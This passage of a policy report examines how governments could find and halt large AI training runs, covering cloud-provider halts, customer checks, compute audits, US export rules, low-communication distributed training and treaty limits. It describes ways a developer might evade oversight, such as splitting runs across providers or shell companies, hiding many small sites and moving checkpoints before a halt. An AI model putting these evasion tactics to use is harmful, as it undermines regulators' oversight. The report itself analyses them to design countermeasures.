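Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent. Confidential computing also protects data while a chip processes it, by keeping it in a sealed-off part of the hardware that the provider cannot read. Many recent chips, including the H100, offer this.

Under confidential computing, the provider still knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, and it can measure their power use and the volume of traffic between them. It may lose the detailed measurements from inside each machine. The provider should therefore be able to estimate a job's size almost as well as before, but it should find the job's type harder to judge and be unable to identify the model.

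The same technology could let a customer prove one fact, such as that it had not used a particular dataset, without revealing others. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that work on auditing training had progressed less than work on auditing finished models.

### A halt through the provider

If the developer will not stop its run, officials could ask the provider to do it in five steps.

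1. Receive the order. It should name the developer and, as far as officials know them, the site, the number of chips and the starting date. The provider would be breaking off service to a paying customer, so it will want a clear legal duty to do so. *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded that the US government would need new powers to make providers halt training runs, and California's recommended shutdown power is aimed at developers.
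2. Match the order to an account. The provider searches its customer records, then looks for accounts with enough chips on one network. If the tenant is a reseller, the provider has to ask which of the reseller's customers is using the machines, and that question could reach the developer before the halt does.
3. Suspend the account. The provider should block outgoing traffic first, because a checkpoint can leave over a fast link in minutes. It then stops the machines and cancels the passwords and keys that could restart them.
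4. Preserve the checkpoints. The newest one may be on disks inside the rented machines, and cloud providers commonly erase such disks before the next customer arrives. The provider therefore has to freeze them, along with the shared storage. It can preserve encrypted files without being able to read them, and a court could later order the customer to hand over the key.
5. Look for other accounts. The same owner, payment details, administrators or login addresses may appear on a second account in another region. Each provider can search only its own records, so officials would have to put the same question to the others.

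The provider could complete all five steps and still shut down far more than the training run. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so suspending all of either company's accounts with a main provider could cut off public access to its products to stop one unreleased model. Suspending a reseller's account would stop all its tenants, including any that were serving customers.

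The provider can limit this harm by switching off only the reserved cluster, if the order identifies it. It could also reduce the number of chips available to the account. That would only slow the run, but it might be a sensible first response while officials work out which job to stop.

The provider could also suspend the wrong customer if two companies are renting similar clusters at the same site and only one is defying an order. It could ask both to explain their work first, but that would give the guilty one time to copy its checkpoint. To prevent this, the provider could block large outgoing transfers from both accounts during the questioning, which would do much less damage than shutting both down.

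The provider may also have reasons to interpret an order narrowly or broadly. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a provider with close financial ties to a developer, as Amazon has to Anthropic, gains from the developer's progress and so has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reports. SpaceXAI, which rents machines at Colossus 1 to its competitor Anthropic, could instead gain by shutting down more than the order required. In both cases, someone independent should check what the provider has switched off.

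### Know-your-customer checks

Step 2 works only if the provider knows who its customer really is. Banks have long had a duty to find this out about their own customers, called "know your customer", or KYC.

Avellar and Grunewald set out a stricter version for risky sales of exported chips. The seller collects the buyer's registration number, owners and their shares, directors, intended use and the addresses where the chips will be. It compares the names with US lists of restricted companies and people, then signs a form stating that it has done so and resolved any warning signs. They suggest that cloud providers could also compare a customer's declared use with its known business and question mismatches, such as a biology laboratory renting an unusual amount of computing power. They rate this comparison as low in effectiveness by itself, since a front company can claim to be in a business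 that needs many chips.

Few customers rent enough computing power for a large training run, so providers could afford to investigate each one properly. *Governing Through the Cloud* mentions the banking practice of commissioning intelligence reports on high-risk clients and their true owners.

A halt requires different information from an export check, because a domestic developer defying an order probably won't be on any list of restricted buyers. The provider needs to know who ultimately controls the account, who can end its jobs, and whom to call outside business hours. A reseller would have to collect the same details and pass them to the provider, or at least produce them immediately when an order arrived.

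Someone also has to verify that the seller did its checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits by accredited reviewers for customers above a certain size. A seller could avoid an audit by not reporting that a customer had passed that size, so BIS would automatically compare sellers' reports with licences and shipping records. For cloud customers, the obvious records to compare are the bills.

### Compute provisioning audits

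An identity check doesn't show how much computing a customer has received. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose compute provisioning audits, in which a cloud provider adds up each large customer's use and BIS or an accredited auditor reviews the result. The provider calculates:

computing used = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips really achieve. For the example run, with the H100's 8-bit peak and a utilisation of 20%, the result is:

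1.979 × 10^15 × 0.20 × 2.5 × 10^6 × 100,000 = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just below the 10^26 threshold, and at 21% utilisation it would be just above. A provider that hasn't measured utilisation has to assume a figure, so it can't reliably tell which side of the threshold such a customer is on. The provider must also match the figure to the number format. In the common 16-bit format, the H100's peak is half as high, so the same run would have a utilisation of about 40%.

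The auditor then compares the sum of all jobs with the total hours on the bills. This should expose a provider that leaves a large job out of a customer's report, unless the provider has also altered the bills. The auditor would need to account for every chip in the building to catch a job disguised as the provider's own work or as idle time. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective for export control and note that nobody yet uses it for that purpose.

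Under the proposal, cloud providers would report twice a year, which is far too slow for stopping a run. The audits would be more useful for checking, long after a halt, that no customer had secretly finished the training.

A running count of each customer's computing use would alert officials sooner. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at code or data, and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. With a warning at a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, officials would hear of the 29-day run after about a week. They would hear of a single job using all of Colossus 2 after about half a day, leaving a day and a half to act.

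### US rules on cloud customers

US rules and proposals on cloud customers have dealt mainly with foreigners. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. A year later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports.

US export rules also left a gap for renting chips abroad. From October 2023, they barred the export of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. As Sheppard explains, the rules did not expressly say whether this included renting out the chips' computing power, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew up to serve Chinese customers.

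A new BIS rule closed much of this gap when it took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives substantial computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. INF Tech's cluster would have been at least three times the limit. A cluster of 750 H100s would need more than ten years for the example run, so the rule covers many customers who could not carry out a large run.

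National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the limit applies to linked data centres together and includes access through intermediaries, so splitting the work between buildings or renting through a go-between does not avoid the rule. Chips already installed can also come under the rule if the data centre starts using them for such customers. BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before selling. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

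These records could lead an official from a foreign cloud provider to its Chinese customer. They would be much less useful if the customer were British or American, because the limit does not apply to companies from those countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also ended the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, so BIS appears to have lost the twice-yearly inventory reports that came with it.

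The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also argued for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it lacked the authority to act without one. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, according to Sheppard. The House passed the Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In mid-November, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Senate had not yet passed it. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January,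 supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

Nvidia will not sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. This company policy is much looser than the legal limit for a large buyer. Under Nvidia's policy, a company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese developer, although the data centre would need a BIS licence. Those 49,000 GPUs could finish the example run in about two months.

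None of this requires an American provider to identify an American customer who is training a large model in the United States. Providers still know who their biggest customers are because they negotiate contracts with them, but an official who needs that information urgently has to ask the provider for it or get a court order.

### Dividing work among providers

A reporting threshold is easy to stay under if each provider counts only the computation done on its own machines. If a developer did a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run at each of four providers, none of them would record more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer might move the checkpoint from one provider to the next, or use all four at once with low-communication training. Banks face the same problem when criminals split a large payment into small ones to avoid an automatic report, a practice known as "structuring".

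Recording how fast a customer uses computing power, as well as the total it uses, helps against the first approach. An account that uses 100,000 H100s for a week and then closes has done less than a quarter of the run, but at a rate that would have reached the threshold within a month. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends measuring both speed and total. Speed reveals much less when many small accounts work at the same time, and someone would have to add up the records of several providers.

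Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform on which providers would share such records, much as financial institutions share signs of fraud. This could do customers considerable harm, because the records would expose much the same secrets to direct competitors as a leaked register of training runs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop models as well as renting out machines. Providers could also use the records to see which customers were worth poaching, or to avoid competing on price.

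A neutral body could add up each customer's usage instead. Each provider would send it only the customer's legal identity and monthly chip-hours, and it would contact officials only if the customer's total crossed the threshold. Providers could leave out small customers. If they reported every customer above 5% of the threshold, a developer would need at least 20 accounts to keep the whole run out of the records. Replacing names with hashes would do little to hide customers' identities, because anyone could hash a list of known AI companies and look for matches. The neutral body would have to add a secret key to the hashes and guard it well.

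Even a complete set of records would fail if the developer used a different shell company at each provider and nobody had found the common owner. Sharing records therefore depends on every provider checking its customers well.

### The objections

Cloud companies' first objection is that they would have to check too many customers. A US advisory committee on telecommunications said the plan to identify all foreign customers would be ineffective against cyber threats, harm privacy and make American providers less competitive. *Governing Through the Cloud* avoids much of this by limiting its proposal to customers who rent enough computing power for the most advanced models. That answer is convincing for a halt, which concerns only very large clusters, but it does not help a provider that has to apply the November rule to a customer with 750 chips.

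Crowell & Moring also warns that the Remote Access Security Act could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has relied on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. That is a good reason to write clear rules and give companies time to adapt, but a weaker reason to exempt a $100 million contract from any check on who is behind it.

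Privacy advocates worry that records collected for one purpose will be used for another. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites the US government's use of its foreign-intelligence powers in 2022 to obtain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The paper recommends that providers keep most records themselves and hand them over only under existing legal powers or when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It also points out that European data-protection law protects individuals more than companies, so a record that a company rented 100,000 chips raises fewer problems than a record of someone's emails.

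This answers the objection to keeping customers' names and chip-hours, the records most needed for a halt. It is a weaker answer for constant measurements from inside each machine, which might reveal something about a customer's data or methods. A provider could collect these measurements only from clusters large enough for a dangerous run and delete them after a few months, while keeping the bills for longer.

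Rules that covered only rented machines would also favour companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes treating a company's internal use as if it were a customer's. But the company would then be checking itself, so a government would need outside auditors.

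## Can a run spread over many sites be found and stopped?

A developer can spread one training run over several sites, whether it owns the machines or rents them. How much this hinders a halt depends on how large the sites are and who controls them.

The biggest companies link their own very large data centres. Microsoft has joined its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". The company added more than 120,000 miles of optical fibre across the United States in a year, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). All of this is public, and Epoch AI has estimated the Atlanta site's cost at about $24 billion.

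A single controller could scatter a run over many small sites. No very large run of this kind is publicly known. The sites might not be identifiable in satellite images, but the controller could stop them all.

In an open network, strangers contribute machines over the internet, often for payment. The run is public because the organisers have to recruit participants, but the participants may be anonymous and live anywhere.

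| Arrangement | How visible is it? | Whom must an order reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres linked by one company | Highly visible; each site appears in satellite images and usually in permits | The developer; if it refuses, the cloud provider or the operator of every site |
| Many small sites under one controller | Hardly visible; each site may look like any other small building | The controller, if officials can identify it; otherwise someone at every site |
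| Open network of volunteers | The run is public, but its participants may be unknown | The organiser and the services it depends on; otherwise dozens of participants or more |

### How distant sites train one model

In synchronous training across several sites, each site has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data, but has to exchange results with the others after every step. Google's private network was fast enough to train its first Gemini model this way across several data centres, as *Gemini* (2023) describes. An ordinary internet connection is far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that synchronous training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed.

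An older method called local SGD reduces the traffic. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting parameters a little at a time.) Each site trains its copy separately for a number of steps, written H, and only then do the sites average their copies. They therefore communicate only once every H steps. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced a refinement called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which works like this:

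1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on different data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference is its update.
4. The sites average their updates.
5. They apply the average to the starting parameters, and all of them begin the next round from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0. One site ends the round with 4.6 and another with 4.8, so their updates are 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.3, and the shared parameter becomes 4.7. Local SGD would also give 4.7. DiLoCo also adds momentum in step 5, so each round continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This produces much better models. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo worked with H as high as 500, with only a small loss of performance.

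The updates themselves are large. A model with 50 billion parameters, at four bytes each, produces an update of 200 gigabytes (GB). Over a 400 Gbps link, a normal speed inside a modern data centre, sending it takes:

200 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ (4 × 10^11 bits per second) = 4 seconds

Over a 100 megabit per second (Mbps) internet connection, it takes:

200 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

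Compression can shorten this considerably. SparseLoCo, a method described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), sends only the largest changes and saves the rest to add to the next round's update. In the largest run to use it, each site divided most of its parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 changes from each block. Every change needed 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which makes 896 bits per block instead of 131,072. That is a 146-fold reduction, and it brings the slow transfer down to:

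16,000 seconds ÷ 146 = about 110 seconds

If the sites train for 20 minutes between exchanges, a 110-second transfer takes up about 8% of their time.

Compression also weakens the safeguard of giving each group of chips only a slow link to the outside. With SparseLoCo, the exchange that took four and a half hours in the earlier example would take less than four minutes. Inspectors would have to set a much lower speed limit on the link or examine what the machines were sending.

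### What developers have trained this way

Large companies already train some of the most advanced models across linked data centres. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the run's "goodput", or rate of useful training progress, was 93%, compared with 97% for the first Gemini model, which was trained on a smaller scale. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* notes that OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5.

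Training over the open internet is much further behind. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest such run to date. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without approval. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

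The table gives the main runs for which developers have published details. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. Computing totals use a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word).

| Run | Who took part | Parameters | Computing used | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | Up to 14 approved sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
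| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | Approved participants | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | Anyone with suitable hardware | 72 billion | About 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test (Google, 2026) | Four US regions, one company | 12 billion | Not published | Not published |

Covenant-72B outscored Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text and scored 65.6% in the same comparison, though Llama 2 did better on several other tests. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computing that went into Grok 4. The 100,000 H100s in the month-long example run could complete Covenant-72B's training in under three and a half hours.

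The connections were probably also better than an ordinary home's. Lidin and colleagues report a download limit of 500 Mbps per node. By their compression figures, each update was about 2 GB, and every participant had to download up to 20 per round. That would take more than ten minutes at 500 Mbps, not 70 seconds, so the limit may have applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips. In this design, the download also grows with the number of participants, which makes it harder to expand the network to thousands of sites.

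Google's test is more relevant to a company with its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training across the four regions needed connections of only 2–5 Gbps and finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. A company could therefore train across distant sites without laying special fibre, although the test model was small by current standards.

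Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because the machines that generate attempts need little contact with each other. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so the machines don't have to wait for every update. Officials would struggle to shut down hundreds of such machines. They could more easily shut down the smaller group of computers that adjusts the parameters, and the model would stop changing without it.

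Epoch AI estimates that the computing behind the largest training runs on open-internet networks has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the most advanced models. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts they will this decade, because they would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak computing power. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth around $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10^27. That would exceed any training run known today, but Bitcoin pays its participants for computing in a way that no AI network has matched.

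### A single run on 23 large sites

Large companies could spread much larger runs over many sites using ordinary synchronous training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a design with 23 data centres, each next to an existing gas power plant in the eastern half of the United States. Each plant has 300–800 MW to spare, and together the sites would draw 10 GW. They could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

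The sites would need about 5 seconds to process each batch of data. Epoch wanted to spend no more than 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, combining the results. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fibre that would join the sites. Most of the remaining time would be spent sending updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters, which requires links of 6 million gigabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

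Such links would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Even if training had to pause during every exchange between sites, the run would last at most five days longer than on a single campus.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Power is the main reason to spread out, since utilities hesitate to supply several gigawatts in one place. But a run spread over many sites has more links that can break down, and the company would need permits in many states. Some future training method might also require faster communication than distant sites can provide.

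A run like this would be easy to find. The average site would draw about 435 MW, three times as much as the example run, and the fibre route would need its own permits. One order would be enough if the company obeyed, but if it refused, officials would have to deal with 23 sites under several state governments and utilities. Even then, closing one site would stop a fully synchronous run until engineers rearranged the work, because every step uses every site.

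### Why closing some sites may only slow a run

Developers are working to remove that weakness. Like Meta's newer method, Gemini 2.5's training system keeps running when some of its chips fail. It loses tens of seconds, then continues at about 97% of its normal speed while the failed chips recover.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, collects updates and sends back the improved parameters. It doesn't wait for every learner. In most of the experiments it needed an update from only one to proceed, although it waited briefly for others if there was time. A learner that returns after a breakdown copies the current model from another learner and carries on.

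A simulation tested the method on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. At least one learner was always working. Actual training runs produced models with up to 9 billion parameters that performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

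A partial closure would look much like a breakdown to this system. Suppose a developer has spread a run ten times the size of Grok 4's over eight equal sites that together match Colossus 2, and has 49 days of training left. If officials close two of the sites, the other six need:

49 days ÷ 0.75 = about 65 days

Closing four would leave 98 days. This would delay the run, but it would still finish unless officials closed the rest or the developer gave up. The developer could also replace the closed sites with new ones, because the same software lets learners join during a run.

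Losing many sites might harm the model as well as delay it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports a simulation in which quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived on time. This is weak evidence about large runs, because the simulation used a different training method on a very small model, and Toth and Oprisa's company is developing that method. A government should not count on ruining the model by closing only some of the sites.

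Officials who have to act without the developer's cooperation should close all the sites they know of at the same time. Closing them one by one would warn whoever controls the run and give them time to move a checkpoint out of reach.

### What scattered sites still share

Even a run that survives the loss of many sites usually depends on a few things that all of them use.

The controller is the most useful target for an order to stop, because a company that runs every site can end the job everywhere with one command. No one can do that to the participants' machines in an open network, but Covenant-72B still had organisers who designed the run, supplied the data and changed the settings during training, so an order to Covenant AI would have been a sensible first step. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, could also bind participants who knowingly helped to defy an order, though officials would have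 to identify them first.

Officials could also target the coordination servers. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer holds the official copy of the parameters and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Without it, the learners could keep training separately, but their copies of the model would diverge. The syncer is small compared with the learners, so a determined developer could replace it quickly. Officials should preserve its records when they shut it down. It communicates with every learner, so they could use its logs to find sites they had missed.

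Covenant-72B relied on a program called a validator, which scored each update and chose which ones to use. Participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the exchange would have stopped until the organisers found another service. Ordering Cloudflare to close them would have been far easier than finding 70 participants.

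The network ran on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that pays people for contributing computing power, and these rewards kept participants interested. Lidin and colleagues deliberately kept slightly more participants active than they needed, so that a newcomer could quickly replace anyone who left. Shutting down one participant's machines would therefore have achieved little. Stopping the rewards would probably have driven many participants away, but no single company can switch off a blockchain. Officials could instead pressure the exchanges where participants convert their rewards into ordinary money.

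Checkpoints are the hardest to control. In both DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every site or group holds a full copy of the model, so a run on 20 sites leaves at least 20 copies. Covenant AI also published checkpoints from during and after training, under a licence that lets anyone use them. After that, officials could only watch for anyone gathering enough chips to continue the training.

### Rahman's countermeasures

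The hardest case is a controller who deliberately hides many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that sites below every registration threshold could together exceed some legal limits on training computation, but that the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run. The paper also proposes ways to close this gap. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty contains one of the limits.

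The first step is to track chips. Training spread over many sites is less efficient than training in one place, so it needs more chips, and these are harder to obtain when a register covers most of the world's chips. Location checks would help to find the sites. Future chips could also require renewable licences and block fast connections to chips outside an approved group. Chips already in use generally lack these functions, and whoever controls the run could combine old, unregistered chips with new ones.

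Investigators could use forensic accounting to find a large scattered run, because it requires heavy spending on chips, buildings and staff. They could audit organisations they suspect of hiding such a run. Rahman compares this to the search for structured payments in banking. Several companies that buy similar equipment with money from the same source would deserve attention even if each purchase was unremarkable.

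Whistleblowing becomes more effective as the number of sites grows. A controller with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines at each, and any of them could report the run. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report export violations, and Rahman wants similar rewards for reporting unauthorised training. Whistleblowing requires no new hardware, but it works poorly against a foreign government that can intimidate its own staff.

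A memory threshold would close a loophole in existing and proposed rules, which define a cluster only by its computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Several of them can hold a large model while staying below a limit on speed, and a larger model makes scattered training more efficient. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster that exceeds either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. At the 14 bytes per parameter used earlier for a checkpoint, this much memory holds:

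1,280 × 10^9 bytes ÷ 14 bytes = about 91 billion parameters

Anyone training a larger model would have to register or split the model between sites, which would add further delays and errors. Rahman estimates that the change would force a secret developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Ordinary workstations and single eight-chip H100 servers would remain exempt.

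A short-notice inspection of one site can lead to others, since the site may hold a copy of the model, network addresses and the names of suppliers. Rahman warns against inspecting a suspected network one site at a time, because modern training software can tolerate losing a few sites. The table gives Rahman's ratings.

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
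|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Rahman considers forensic accounting very well suited to finding scattered runs but doesn't rate it separately. Limits on internet speed would affect millions of ordinary customers. Monitoring traffic would achieve little because nearly all of it is encrypted, and compressed updates are small enough to resemble normal use.

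These ratings are one researcher's judgment and have not been tested in practice. The "high" rating for a chip register assumes a nearly complete register, which would take years to build. Whistleblower rewards and financial investigations could start much sooner.

### Does dispersal defeat compute governance?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that some people worry scattered training will make it much harder for governments to track who has enough computing power for the most advanced models. Ansari counts scattered training among the main threats to policies based on computing power. One problem is that software that recognises training jobs becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several cloud providers.

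The worry that a run spread over many sites can't be found or stopped is exaggerated for linked data centres. Microsoft's sites are just as visible when it connects them, and a halt order can still go to one well-known developer. Open networks are a greater legal problem, but so far they are small and operate publicly.

A run that one hidden controller spreads over many sites is a more serious problem, though it becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight reduced quality as much as dividing the computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times the computing of a run at one site to reach the same quality. Epoch calls this a naive extrapolation, and better methods may reduce the loss.

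A very large secret run looks impractical. At the efficiency assumed throughout, a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would need about 400,000 H100s for a year in one place. Spreading it over many sites, with a sixfold penalty, would raise that to 2.4 million H100s, which would draw more than 3 gigawatts. That is about 12% of the world's AI computing power and half as much as Google holds. A controller might hide individual buildings, but it could hardly buy that many chips without the manufacturers noticing.

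The sceptics have a better case about runs just above today's legal thresholds, which need far fewer chips. Even so, Rahman thinks the extra cost currently makes hiding unattractive. A developer that faces no ban has good reason to use an efficient data centre. Strict government limits would change that incentive, so the rules themselves could lead more developers to hide their runs.

Strict limits could also make slow, hidden runs more worthwhile. When chips, training methods and budgets improve quickly, a long run is pointless because somebody who starts later with better equipment will finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch in which the longest sensible run is one divided by the sum of the three growth rates. With current growth of 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, that gives:

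1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) = 0.375 years, or about four and a half months

Rahman expects the limit to rise to about two years under a treaty that greatly slowed progress. A developer training in secret could then use far fewer chips, but it would have to keep its staff quiet and its suppliers unsuspicious for much longer.

Rahman's estimates are uncertain in both directions. The formulas for lost efficiency come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, and Rahman extends them to models at least ten times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B has since performed better than some of those assumptions imply. On the other hand, Rahman assumes that a secret developer can find enough good training data for the largest runs without repeating any, and that all the sites report on time. The estimates are therefore a good reason to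 add memory to registration thresholds now, which would cost little, but not to abandon registers of large clusters, where nearly all the biggest runs still take place.

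## What if the run is in another country?

A government can order its own companies to stop training wherever their machines are. A US developer that rents a cluster in Malaysia can end a job there with the same command it would use in Texas. The order has no force when the developer, the owner of the machines and the operator of the building are all under another government's authority.

### What one government can do alone

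| Who is involved | What the government can do | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Its own developer, using machines abroad | Order the developer to stop | A foreign subsidiary or partner may hold a checkpoint and carry on |
| A foreign developer, renting from one of its cloud providers | Order the provider to lock the tenant out | The host country may order the provider to keep the service running |
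| A foreign developer and owner, using chips it controls the export of | Enforce the export conditions and refuse further chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| A foreign developer and owner, using foreign chips | Press the host government, or impose sanctions | The host government may support the run |

Export conditions have the most force while the buyer still wants more chips. A licence could require the buyer to keep an inventory, admit inspectors at short notice and stop a named run on request. The first two duties resemble measures already under way, since Nvidia plans to visit its foreign customers and the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require audits. Requiring the buyer to stop a run would go further than the November rule on remote access, which restricts who may use the chips but not what they train. Site visits also need the host government's consent,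 because US officials have no authority abroad.

Sanctions can cut a developer off from banks, suppliers and customers, but they often take months or years to hurt. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take 98 days on a site like Colossus 2, so a government would have to threaten sanctions before the run began. Diplomatic pressure can work faster, because a host government that agrees to help can send its own police to the data centre.

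Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an international agreement if strong export controls preserved its lead and strong security stopped anyone from stealing model parameters. It could then govern the most advanced AI development through domestic law, at least for a while. Neither condition is assured today. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If one developer could use them all, it would finish the run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about five months.

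Some strategists would go beyond sanctions. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed close to it. The main objection is that the target may retaliate, which could lead to a wider conflict. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, list such deterrence as a fallback if a rival refuses inspections, but warn that retaliatory sabotage could spiral out of control. A state would also need good intelligence about what a foreign cluster was training, because a mistake could start a conflict over a harmless run.

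### A treaty with a limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It therefore proposes a coalition led by both countries. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted a worldwide moratorium that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

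The Scher draft sorts training by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The country reports the code, data and planned FLOP in advance; US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

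These limits are very low by current standards. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the size of the largest run the draft would normally allow. The draft sets them low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep making it possible to train more capable models with smaller runs.

Every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. At the efficiency assumed throughout, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP and break the ban. But Rahman calculates that two such clusters linked together could do it within two years.

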